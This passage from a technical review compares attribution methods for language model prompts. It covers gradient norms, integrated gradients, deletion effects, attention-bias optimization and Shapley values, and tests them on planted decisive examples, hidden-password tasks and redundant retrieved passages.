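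Planting a decisive passage works as a test only if the model can't get the answer elsewhere, such as from a fact it learned in training. A model can also guess well without using the planted passage, which affected one of the main experiments.

### One decisive example among many

Ye and colleagues planted a worked example that settles which of two rules the model should follow. In one of their six tasks, each example is a row of letters followed by an answer:

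- a a b a → b
- g g j g → j
- k i k k → k
- o o o p → ?

The first two rows fit two rules: pick the third letter, or pick the odd one out. In the third row, the third letter is k and the odd one out is i. The row's answer is k, so the correct rule is to pick the third letter, and the model should complete the last row with o. If the third row's answer had been i, the correct completion would have been p.

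The real prompts had 10, 50 or 100 examples, and only one example in each prompt distinguished the two rules. Its position varied at random, and each rule was correct for half of the 200 questions. Four other tasks set one rule against another, such as doubling a number of tokens or adding a fixed number. The sixth task was to look up a value in a list of pairs, with no competing rules.

To make sure the models could do the tasks, the researchers first trained them further on similar prompts with different words. The models then answered nearly all questions correctly in most cases, and the researchers discarded the wrong answers. Without any examples in the prompt, the further-trained models did no better than chance, so they hadn't memorized the tasks. The models without this further training showed similar trends.

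The researchers scored each example by summing its token scores or, for erasure, by removing the whole example. They then counted how often the decisive example ranked first. With ten examples, a random choice would succeed 10% of the time.

Erasure was the most accurate method overall. Of the three gradient methods, the gradient norm usually did best, and integrated gradients did worst on all six tasks. Attention weights mostly failed. No method did well on three tasks about the grammar or capital letters of short phrases.

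### When deletion misses the planted example

Only one example resolves the ambiguity, so erasure should have been close to perfect. For the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, it was close to perfect on only one of the five tasks with competing rules. The table shows how often this model still answered correctly without the decisive example, depending on which rule was correct.

| Task | Correct without the example, first rule | Correct without the example, second rule | Accuracy of erasure |
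|---|---|---|---|
| Third letter or odd one out | 98.0% | 0.5% | 56.0% |
| Verb or object | 100% | 0% | 50.3% |
| Tense or article | 98.0% | 2.0% | 50.0% |
| Adjective or title case | 68.5% | 31.5% | 51.1% |
| Multiply or add | 34.5% | 65.5% | 92.2% |

In the letter task, the model picked the third letter by default. When that default was right, removing the decisive example changed almost nothing, so the example with the highest erasure score was more or less random. If erasure always finds the decisive example on the half of the questions where the default is wrong, and finds it 10% of the time on the other half, its accuracy is 55%, which is close to the first three rows.

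Where deletion disagrees with the answer key, the model's answer didn't depend on the planted text, so the key is wrong about the cause. The same was true of the note about a pandas function in the first section. Ye and colleagues instead treat the disagreement as a limitation of deletion. A gradient method that matched the key on every question in the letter task would disagree with deletion on over 40% of them.

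In the last row, the model had only a weak preference for adding. When the preference for the right answer is weak, deleting the decisive example still lowers that answer's probability, and erasure can detect the drop. The adjective task doesn't fit this explanation as well, because the model's overall preference was about as weak there and erasure still missed nearly half the time. The model may have been confident about each question but switched rules between questions.

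### An earlier version with three examples

A Japanese paper by the same researchers, *文脈内学習における文脈内事例の寄与度推定* (葉, 栗林 and colleagues, 2024), reports results on the letter task with only three examples and two Llama 2 models. The gradient norm found the decisive example more than 80% of the time. The other five methods, including erasure, stayed near the chance rate of 33%.

Erasure failed here even though removing the decisive example lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 66% to 47%, while removing one of the others left it at 65%. The erasure method in this paper replaced one token at a time with zeros and added up the effects. In the later study, which removed whole examples, erasure was the best method. The two studies also differ in their models, training and number of examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing whole examples. But it is consistent with the earlier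 warning that the effects of deleting single tokens needn't add up to the effect of deleting a passage.

Position also strongly affected the results. For the larger Llama model, the contrastive gradient norm always gave the first example the top score. The decisive example appeared equally often in each of the three positions, so a method that always picks the first is right a third of the time without detecting anything. The later study also found that every method's accuracy depended on position, although the pattern varied between tasks.

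### More examples and larger models

Adding examples makes the test harder, because the chance rate falls from 10% with ten examples to 1% with a hundred. The gradient norm nonetheless remained accurate. For four models and six tasks, Ye and colleagues report the correlation between accuracy and the number of examples, along with the size of the change, presumably the gap between the highest and lowest accuracy. The table counts how many of these 24 combinations trend in each direction. "Asking the model" means prompting it to name the most helpful example.

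| Method | Accuracy tended to rise | Accuracy tended to fall | Size of the rises | Size of the falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 16 | 8 | 6 to 49 points | 1 to 7 points |
| Gradient times input | 10 | 13 | 2 to 41 points | 2 to 28 points |
| Asking the model | 0 | 24 | | 6 to 90 points |

Gradient times input had no trend in the remaining combination. Each correlation uses only three prompt sizes, so a single row of the results means little. But the norm's losses were all small and many of its gains were large, which is good evidence that extra passages don't necessarily make it worse at picking out the decisive one. The passages were very short, though. A hundred of these examples probably total about a thousand tokens, less than the average HotpotQA prompt in the AttriBoT tests.

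As models got larger, gradient methods tended to become less accurate, while asking the model worked better, especially on the letter task and the lookup task. This trend is based on three Gemma models (2, 9 and 27 billion parameters) and two Llama models (7 and 13 billion).

Ye and colleagues don't explain why larger models were harder. Greater confidence is an unlikely reason, because it doesn't change the ranking when the answer is a single token. Larger models have more layers, so there are more places where a gradient can be misleading. They might also have stronger default rules, in which case erasure should also get worse as models get larger. The figures on default rules cover only the smallest Gemma model, so they can't be used to test this.

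### Why the simple norm beat integrated gradients

Integrated gradients copes well with confident answers, but that was probably no advantage here, since confidence doesn't affect the ranking for one-token answers.

Ye and colleagues suggest that the path itself is the problem. They imagine that the path from zero to a single word such as "excellent" might pass near "okay" and "good", which are still relevant to the question. But a prompt full of letters and arrows may not define any task at half strength. The slopes there would then measure the model's response to a meaningless input, and the average would mix them with the slopes that matter. Findings from earlier sections also suggest a problem with the path, since normalization hides much of the path from zero and the slopes near zero can favour early tokens whatever they are.

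Changing the baseline from zeros to padding tokens made integrated gradients less accurate on all six tasks in the smallest Gemma model, which rules out one easy fix. A baseline that blanks a single example and keeps the others might still work, and it would be much closer to what erasure measures.

In the main comparison, integrated gradients explained only the probability of the right answer, while the other three methods used contrastive scores. This probably made little difference, because the non-contrastive versions of those three methods gave very similar results.

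Ye and colleagues point out that gradient times input depends on the length of each embedding, which largely reflects general properties of a word, such as its frequency. These properties are irrelevant to a rule about letters. Normalization and cancellation within an example may also have hurt the method, as they probably did in the ContextCite tests.

The test also favoured the norm, because the examples were similar enough in length that its bias towards long passages did no harm, and because the test did not measure whether an example made the answer less likely. The case against integrated gradients is not settled, though, since Datta, Wang and colleagues take the opposite view of the method for this same kind of prompt in their 2025 workshop paper, *Integrated Gradients Provides Faithful Language Model Attributions for In-Context Learning*.

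### A password hidden in irrelevant text

A second kind of test, called a needle-in-a-haystack test, hides one relevant sentence in a long stretch of unrelated prose. Researchers first used it to check whether models can find information in long prompts. *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) adapted it to test attribution.

The hidden sentence gives "Yin" as the password to the "zone of Hagazin", a place that no training text describes. It sits among essays on unrelated subjects. The prompt opens with general instructions and ends with a question about the password. After checking that the model answers correctly, the researchers score every token and scale the scores to sum to 1. The hit ratio is the share of the total that falls on the instructions, the hidden sentence and the question. They repeat the test with the hidden sentence at different depths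 in the text and average the results.

The table gives the hit ratios for one-token answers. The "even spread" column gives the share the relevant parts would get if every token had the same score.

| Model | Prompt length in tokens | Even spread | Gradient norm | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 1,000 | 7.5% | 11.5% | 12.2% |
| | 2,000 | 3.8% | 8.2% | 4.4% |
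| | 3,000 | 2.5% | 4.4% | 3.5% |
| | 4,000 | 1.9% | 2.3% | 1.7% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 1,000 | 7.2% | 10.2% | 13.6% |
| | 3,000 | 2.4% | 3.2% | 3.3% |
| | 5,000 | 1.4% | 2.4% | 2.3% |
| | 10,000 | 0.7% | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-Qwen, 14 billion | 1,000 | 8.2% | 9.4% | 10.3% |
| | 3,000 | 2.7% | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| | 5,000 | 1.6% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| | 10,000 | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.5% |

In prompts of 10,000 tokens, both gradient scores placed more than 98% of their total on irrelevant text. AT2, the best of the older methods, placed about 95% there. Zhang and colleagues conclude that existing methods misplace over 90% of the score in prompts of this length, that the error grows with length, and that widely used tools "can be actively misleading" at this length.

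### What a shrinking share means

The figure of 90% is less bad than it sounds, because the relevant parts of the prompt stay at about 75 tokens while the irrelevant text grows. Suppose a method gives each relevant token a score of 10 and each irrelevant token a score of 1. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the relevant parts get 750 of the total score of 1,675, or 45%. In a prompt of 10,000 tokens, they get 750 of 10,675, or 7%. The method distinguishes the two kinds of token equally well in both prompts, but in the longer one 93% of the score falls on irrelevant tokens.

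The hidden sentence can rank first even with a small share of the total score. Suppose a 10,000-token prompt has 500 passages of 20 tokens each, and the hidden sentence gets only 1% of the total score. The other 499 passages average about 0.2% each, so a user who sorts the passages by score would probably see the right one at the top.

The published hit ratios can be used to correct for dilution, by dividing the average score of a relevant token by the average score of an irrelevant one. Lengthening the prompt does not by itself lower this ratio. A ratio of 1 means that the method gives relevant and irrelevant tokens the same score on average.

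| Model | Prompt length in tokens | Gradient norm | Gradient times input | AT2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 1,000 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| | 4,000 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 3.7 |
| Mistral | 1,000 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| | 10,000 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 8.2 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen | 1,000 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| | 10,000 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 6.4 |

On Mistral and DeepSeek-Qwen, all three methods separate relevant from irrelevant tokens at least as well at 10,000 tokens as at 1,000, and AT2 does about twice as well at the longer length. The gradient ratios fall and rise again between those lengths, without a clear trend. The hit ratios for these two models therefore fall because the number of irrelevant tokens grows. Gradients get worse only in the Llama 2 results, where the longest prompts almost fill the 4,096 tokens that the model can read. Zhang and colleagues ran most of their experiments on this 2023 model, so their main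 chart shows the least typical case.

This also resolves most of the apparent conflict with Ye and colleagues. They tested whether the decisive passage ranked first, and adding passages did little to worsen the gradient norm's performance. Zhang and colleagues tested what share of the total saliency the decisive passage received, and that share would have fallen in either experiment.

The corrected figures are still poor for gradients. A relevant token scores only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much as an irrelevant one under the gradient norm, and a longer prompt contains more irrelevant passages that could score highest by chance. The hit ratio also combines the hidden sentence with the instructions and the question. If the question at the end gets most of the relevant share, the hidden sentence may score no higher than the text around it. Reporting the hidden sentence's rank among all sentences would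 show whether this happens.

The gradient norm also should not necessarily be zero on irrelevant text. Slightly changing a word in an irrelevant essay can affect the answer, for instance by drawing a little of the model's attention to that word, even if deleting the word has no effect. Some of the score on irrelevant text therefore reflects real sensitivity to small changes, which is what the norm measures, rather than an error.

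### Signed scores don't have shares

Gradient times input raises a further difficulty because its scores can be negative. Suppose the relevant parts score 3.0, and the irrelevant tokens have positive scores totaling 3.0 and negative scores totaling −5.5. The overall total is 0.5, so scaling the scores to add up to 1 gives the relevant parts a share of 600%. If the overall total were slightly below zero, their share would be negative.

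Taking absolute values first gives a plausible share, 3.0 out of 11.5 or 26%, if the relevant scores are all positive. But it also prevents the irrelevant scores from cancelling. Zhang and colleagues say they scaled all scores to add up to one but don't explain how they treated negative ones. Their figures for gradient times input stay close to an even spread at every length, which suggests that they took absolute values.

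In that case, the experiment tested a different score from the one that estimates the effect of deleting a passage, and the hit ratio can't show whether a method's errors would cancel within each passage.

### Learning which tokens need attention

Zhang and colleagues propose a method called attention bias optimization (ABO), which began with a test on a prompt that contained three contradictory passwords. The model gave the first, "Yin", the highest probability. When the researchers raised the second sentence's attention scores before the softmax, the probability of its password, "Vin", rose from about 14% to about 40% and overtook that of "Yin".

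ABO gives every token in the prompt such an adjustment, α, which applies in all heads and layers. It then searches for the adjustments that minimize

−log p(answer) + λ × Σ σ(αᵢ), summed over all tokens i

where σ squeezes each α into a number between 0 and 1, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The first term rewards adjustments that make the answer more likely, and the second discourages high values on tokens that don't help. The learned adjustments are the scores.

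ABO had by far the highest hit ratios, though they fell from 45% to 15% on Mistral as the prompt grew from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens. By the corrected ratio, a relevant token scored about 11 times as much as an irrelevant one in the short prompts and 25 times as much in the long ones. Yet ABO put about 85% of its score on irrelevant text at 10,000 tokens, so the share alone is again not very informative.

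Lowering every α in the formula by the same amount reduces the penalty but leaves the attention weights unchanged, because a softmax depends only on differences. The search could therefore keep lowering the α values forever, so the final values depend partly on where it starts and stops. Zhang and colleagues do report that results vary between runs.

ABO also takes a lot of computation. It needs 50 to 200 steps, each with a forward and a backward pass, which is roughly as much computation as 100 to 400 forward passes. Deleting each passage in turn would take less computation for a prompt with a few dozen passages. ABO makes more sense for scoring every token in a long prompt.

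### Pruning long prompts on newer models

Another experiment in the same paper is a better guide to how useful gradients are. Zhang and colleagues took questions about long texts from LongBench, a standard set of long-prompt tasks, removed the lowest-scoring tokens first, and checked how often the model still chose the right answer. They used newer and larger models than in most of the password tests. The results below are for Qwen 3 with 14 billion parameters. In the first row, every token has the same score, so the order of removal is presumably random.

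| Score | Accuracy with 50% of tokens removed | With 90% removed | With 95% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same score for every token | 45.5% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| Gradient norm | 79.6% | 41.0% | 10.1% |
| Gradient times input | 79.3% | 41.2% | 9.8% |
| AT2 | 81.2% | 56.0% | 36.2% |
| ABO | 81.7% | 65.1% | 51.2% |

With the gradient norm, accuracy was 80.5% after removing a tenth of the tokens and 79.6% after removing half, so the lower-scoring half contained almost nothing needed for a correct answer. After removing 90%, accuracy was still about eleven times as high as with equal scores. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model gave similar results. Gradient scores barely beat an even spread in the password test, but they were evidently far from random when the test depended on the order of the tokens.

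The two gradient scores fell well behind when only a few tokens could stay. With 95% of tokens removed, ABO kept about five times as many correct answers as either gradient score, and AT2 kept more than three times as many. Finding two or three decisive sentences in a long document is closer to this case than to discarding the less useful half of the tokens. However, the experiment removed scattered tokens, and a passage can rank first even if the method scores many of its words too low. Summing the same scores over sentences, then keeping or deleting whole sentences, would test the passage scores directly.

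## Redundant passages and whether deletion is the right standard

A planted-passage test works because only one passage contains the answer, but documents retrieved for one query tend to overlap, as *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) points out. *MaxShapley* (2025) likewise treats retrieved sources as partly complementary and partly repetitive. If two passages state the same fact, deleting only one may change nothing, so it is less obvious that gradient scores should match deletion effects.

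### Two passages with the same fact

Suppose the output is f = min(1, a + b), where a and b are each 1 if a passage is present and 0 if it is absent. One passage is enough to raise the output to 1, and the other adds nothing. With both present:

- Deleting either passage leaves f at 1, so both deletion effects are 0.
- The slopes are also 0, because a + b = 2 is well above the point where the output stops rising. Gradient times input is therefore 0 for both passages.
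- Integrated gradients from zero raises a and b together. The slope for each is 1 during the first half of the path and 0 during the second half, so each passage scores ½.

The Shapley–Shubik method also gives each passage ½, the average of the 1 it adds if it goes in first and the 0 it adds if it goes in second. This average is called the Shapley value.

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses this case to argue that deletion and gradients both underestimate inputs whose contribution has saturated. But the deletion effects are correct, since the output does stay at 1 when one passage is removed. Integrated gradients is also correct, and it disagrees with deletion because it divides up the difference in output between having both passages and having neither, which is 1.

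The same thing can happen in the lighthouse example. Suppose the prompt has a sixth passage, "The Harwick light shone for the last time in 1954", and the reply still has a probability of 0.80.

| Passages deleted | Probability of the reply | Fall in log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (closed in 1954) | 0.79 | 0.01 |
| 6 (last shone in 1954) | 0.79 | 0.01 |
| 2 and 6 | 0.02 | 3.69 |
| 3 (herring) | 0.79 | 0.01 |
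| 4 (Ada Morrow) | 0.70 | 0.13 |

When passages are deleted one at a time, the two that contain the answer look no more important than the one about herring. If the other passages stay in the prompt, passages 2 and 6 have Shapley values of about 1.84 each, half of their joint effect of 3.69.

### What a score of one half can mean

The Shapley value has a limitation too, because it doesn't distinguish between cases where either passage is enough and cases where both are necessary. Each passage gets ½ in the first case, and also ½ for the product ab, where the answer needs both.

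A second measurement separates these cases. The experimenter adds the passage to a prompt that has neither passage, instead of removing it from the full prompt.

| Function, with a = b = 1 | Effect of removing one passage | Effect of adding one to neither | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, a + b) | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| ab | 1 | 0 | ½ |

With two passages, the Shapley value is the average of the other two columns, so reporting both columns is more informative than reporting only the average.

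Adding more copies also lowers each copy's Shapley value. If ten passages state the same fact and any one is enough, each gets 0.1, and integrated gradients from zero gives the same result. The weights that ContextCite estimates shrink much faster, because removing one of the ten matters only if the other nine are already absent, which happens in one of every 512 random prompts.

Whether ½ is a sensible score depends on its purpose. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) uses the same two-player case to argue against using Shapley values to judge whether an AI model is redundant. Two models with identical responses each get ½, although the system would lose nothing if one of them were removed. For judging redundancy, a deletion effect of zero is the better answer.

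*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) takes the opposite view because it aims to divide credit among AI agents. If three agents each give the same perfect answer, worth 14 points, each gets about 4.7 points of credit under the Shapley value and none under deletion.

### How much redundancy matters in practice

*Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) compares deletion effects and Shapley values computed from the same small neural network, which estimates how useful a set of sentences is for answering a question. In one test, the question is what the latest standard dose of a painkiller is and who issued it. Two of the ten sentences give the new dose, and two others name the person who issued it.

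| Sentences | Deletion effects | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| New dose, stated twice | 0, 0.1 | 0.7, 0.8 |
| Who issued it, stated twice | 0, −0.1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Old dose withdrawn | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Old dose | −1 | −0.8 |
| Four irrelevant sentences | −0.1 to 0 | −0.1 to 0 |

Deletion does not distinguish the four duplicated sentences from notes about hallway lights and lost access cards. However, the researchers wrote this example to expose the problem, and the scores come from a network with 3 million parameters, not from a language model's answer probabilities.

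On ordinary benchmarks, Shapley values and deletion were almost equally good at finding the sentences that people had marked as relevant. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen relevant sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen irrelevant one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On HotpotQA, Shapley values scored 0.784 and deletion 0.779. On MS MARCO, a set of web search questions, both scored 0.773. Either these benchmarks contain few exact duplicates or the small network doesn't detect them. Deletion was faster, taking 0.8 seconds on HotpotQA compared with 1.9 for Shapley values.

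### Deletion as a real intervention

The case for treating deletion effects as ground truth has three premises: deletion is a real intervention, its effect depends only on the model's outputs, not on how it computes them, and it answers a question that users ask.

Deletion is certainly an intervention, whereas a gradient only predicts what would happen. (The shortened prompt may be unnatural, but this is a smaller problem for whole passages than for words.)

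The objection is that intervening on one cause can miss causes that back each other up. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates this with an example of what philosophers call overdetermination. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same time, and either rock would have broken it. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, but it would be odd to conclude that neither rock broke it.

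A related case is preemption, where one cause acts first and another would have taken over. Suppose the model copies "1954" from passage 2 and would copy it from passage 6 only if passage 2 were missing. Passage 2 supplied the date, yet its deletion effect is almost zero. Shapley values don't solve this problem either, because if both passages have the same effect in every combination, they get equal scores, whichever one the model used.

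Mueller still recommends interventions, partly because experimenters have complete control over a neural network and can run as many as they like. He also argues that causes inside a network usually add to each other, so each has at least some measurable effect alone. This happens in the function min(1, a + b) when a = 0.6 and b = 0.8. Deleting a lowers the output by 0.2 and deleting b lowers it by 0.4, so deletion detects both passages, while gradient times input is still zero for both.

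This reply is weaker for passages than for the neurons and attention heads that Mueller discusses, because two web pages can easily contain the same sentence. But redundancy is also simpler to handle in passages, because an experimenter can read them, group those that state the same fact, and delete each group together. Testing every combination isn't practical, since a prompt with 41 sentences has 820 pairs and 10,660 sets of three.

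### What the model computes

You et al. defend deletion as a reference on the grounds that two networks computing the same function always get the same deletion effects. Their example with differently ordered multiplications shows that AttnLRP doesn't have this property.

This is a good reason to reject AttnLRP as a standard, but it isn't a reason to choose deletion in particular. You et al. note that integrated gradients also has the property. So does the Shapley value, since it uses only the model's outputs for different sets of passages.

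A stricter version of the premise does favour deletion over gradients. If two models give the same probabilities for every possible text, deleting a passage must have the same effect in both. Their gradients can still differ, because gradients depend on how the models respond to embeddings between those of real tokens, which no text can produce. Someone who cares only about a model's behaviour on real prompts should regard that difference as irrelevant. But this version doesn't decide between single deletion and Shapley values, because Shapley values can also be computed entirely from real prompts.

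### The question users ask

Liu and colleagues call deletion perhaps the simplest and most interpretable notion of importance. It measures the effect of removing a passage, which is exactly what someone deciding whether to drop a document from a prompt needs to know.

Users often want to know something else, such as where a claim came from. In *Cited but Unused* (November 2026), Abbas, Zia and Windridge tested whether deletion can answer this. They took questions with five retrieved passages each and found values, mostly dates, that appeared in both the passages and the model's answer. They replaced each value with a false one throughout the passages, including the titles, and asked again. They counted the original claim as coming from the passages if the model repeated the false value, and from memory if it gave the original value.

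Across six models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims came from memory. The researchers then tested how well various scores separated these claims from the others. An AUROC of 0.5 is again no better than guessing.

| Score | Range over six models | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Largest fall in the claim's probability when one passage is deleted | 0.541 to 0.667 | 0.61 |
| Change in the claim's probability when all passages are deleted | 0.619 to 0.751 | 0.70 |
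| Change in the model's uncertainty at the disputed value when all passages are deleted | 0.697 to 0.877 | 0.79 |

Single deletion was only a weak guide. ContextCite, which they ran on one 7-billion-parameter model, scored 0.507, close to guessing.

Abbas and colleagues suggest that redundancy and memory explain the weak results. If another passage or the model's memory can supply the same value, deleting one passage has little effect even when the model took the value from it. They didn't test this explanation, and redundancy between passages can't fully explain the results, because deleting all the passages removes that redundancy but raises the average only from 0.61 to 0.70. Concentrating on the disputed value raises it further, so part of the problem may be that the other words in the sentence dilute the signal.

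The study also doesn't measure how well deletion identifies the right passage, because its labels only distinguish claims drawn from any of the passages from claims drawn from memory. Some models also had few claims from memory (6 for the smallest and 35 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model).

Replacing a fact can have a different effect from deleting it. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could produce the original value without any passages for 220 claims. For 191 of these, it still switched to the false value when the passages contained it, so the passages controlled its answer even when it didn't need them to produce the original value.

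Replacement is also an imperfect standard. For the same model, the share of claims from memory was 4.6% when the false date was 2 to 5 years from the real one and 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years away. The largest model sometimes responded that the false value was wrong. Changing only one of two duplicate passages could show which one the model uses, but it would also introduce a contradiction into the prompt.

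### When deletion wins by definition

Evaluations can make deletion look better than it is. Deletion scores each passage by its deletion effect, the fall in log-probability when that passage alone is removed. When an evaluation uses the same measure, no method can beat deletion, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

The extended lighthouse example shows how misleading this can be. Deletion ranks the Ada Morrow passage first, and removing it gives a fall of 0.13. Shapley values rank passages 2 and 6 highest, and removing either one gives a fall of only 0.01. Deletion therefore scores better on the test, although its top passage doesn't contain the date.

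The result reverses if the test removes two passages. The top two passages by deletion are the Ada Morrow passage and one of the three tied at 0.01, so removing them probably causes a fall of about 0.14. The top two by Shapley ranking are the two passages with the date, and removing them causes a fall of 3.69.

None of this invalidates the earlier comparisons as tests of whether gradients predict deletion effects, because a prediction has to be checked against what it predicts. The argument becomes circular only if someone uses the same results to show that deletion effects are the right thing to predict.

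### Different models, different effects

Deletion effects also vary between models. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (June 2026), Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues gave eleven models the true-or-false questions in BoolQ. They deleted each sentence of the prompt in turn and measured the change in the log-odds of "true" against "false". They compared every pair of models using r², the share of the variation in one model's effects explained by a straight-line fit to the other's.

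The median r² was 0.451 for deleting sentences and 0.168 for deleting single words, which correspond to correlations of about 0.67 and 0.41. Random variation between runs doesn't explain the drop, because r² also fell from 0.399 to 0.165 among models that give identical results every time.

The sentence result is well below the correlations of 0.88 and 0.94 that Liu and colleagues found within the Llama family. The two studies differ in their questions and in what they measured, and Chlenski and colleagues mostly compared models from different families. Even within families, their median r² was only 0.489, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.70.

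Two models may depend on different sentences, so disagreement between them doesn't make deletion wrong. But it means that a deletion effect is a fact about one model rather than about the text, so gradients from one model shouldn't be judged by deletions in another. The drop in agreement for single words is more worrying, because word effects may depend heavily on how each model handles a damaged sentence. That would make them a poorer standard than the effects of deleting whole sentences.

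Chlenski and colleagues also found that deletion has trouble explaining some "false" answers. Unlike a "true" answer, which usually rests on one sentence, a "false" answer often rests on what the text doesn't mention. For example, a model asked whether the Harwick lighthouse ever burned down may say no because none of the passages mentions a fire. Deleting any one passage leaves that reason intact, and no way of dividing credit among the passages would express it well.

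### Choosing a score

Deletion is the right standard for a gradient score used to predict what happens when a passage is removed, but not for every use of an attribution score. *Multi-Resolution Attribution from Adaptive Routing State* (2026) makes a similar point about two ways of scoring AI models that solve coding problems as a group. The paper argues that if the rankings differ, the reason may be that the scores mean different things, not that either is wrong.

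| Question | Suitable measurement |
|---|---|
| Would the response be less likely without this passage? | Deletion effect |
| Is this passage enough without the others? | Effect of adding it to a prompt with no other passages |
| Do these passages matter as a group? | Effect of deleting them together |
| How should the passages share the credit? | Shapley value, or integrated gradients with only the passages blanked |
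| Would the answer change if this passage stated something else? | Replacing the fact and asking again |
| How sensitive is the response to tiny changes in this passage? | Gradient norm |
| Does this passage support the statement? | Comparing the two texts |

Gradient times input has no separate row because it is a first-order estimate of the effect of deletion. A score near zero is ambiguous because the passage may be redundant or irrelevant, or the output may be confident.

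A search company that wants to pay the publishers whose pages it uses needs a way to share credit among them. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) proposes Shapley values for this, partly because documents that repeat each other earn less, which encourages original work. Under single deletion, two publishers with the same decisive fact would both get nothing. But Shapley values can also reward copying. If one of the two publishers posts a second copy of its page and the system counts it as a separate document, each of the three pages gets a third of the credit, and that publisher's share rises from a half to two thirds.
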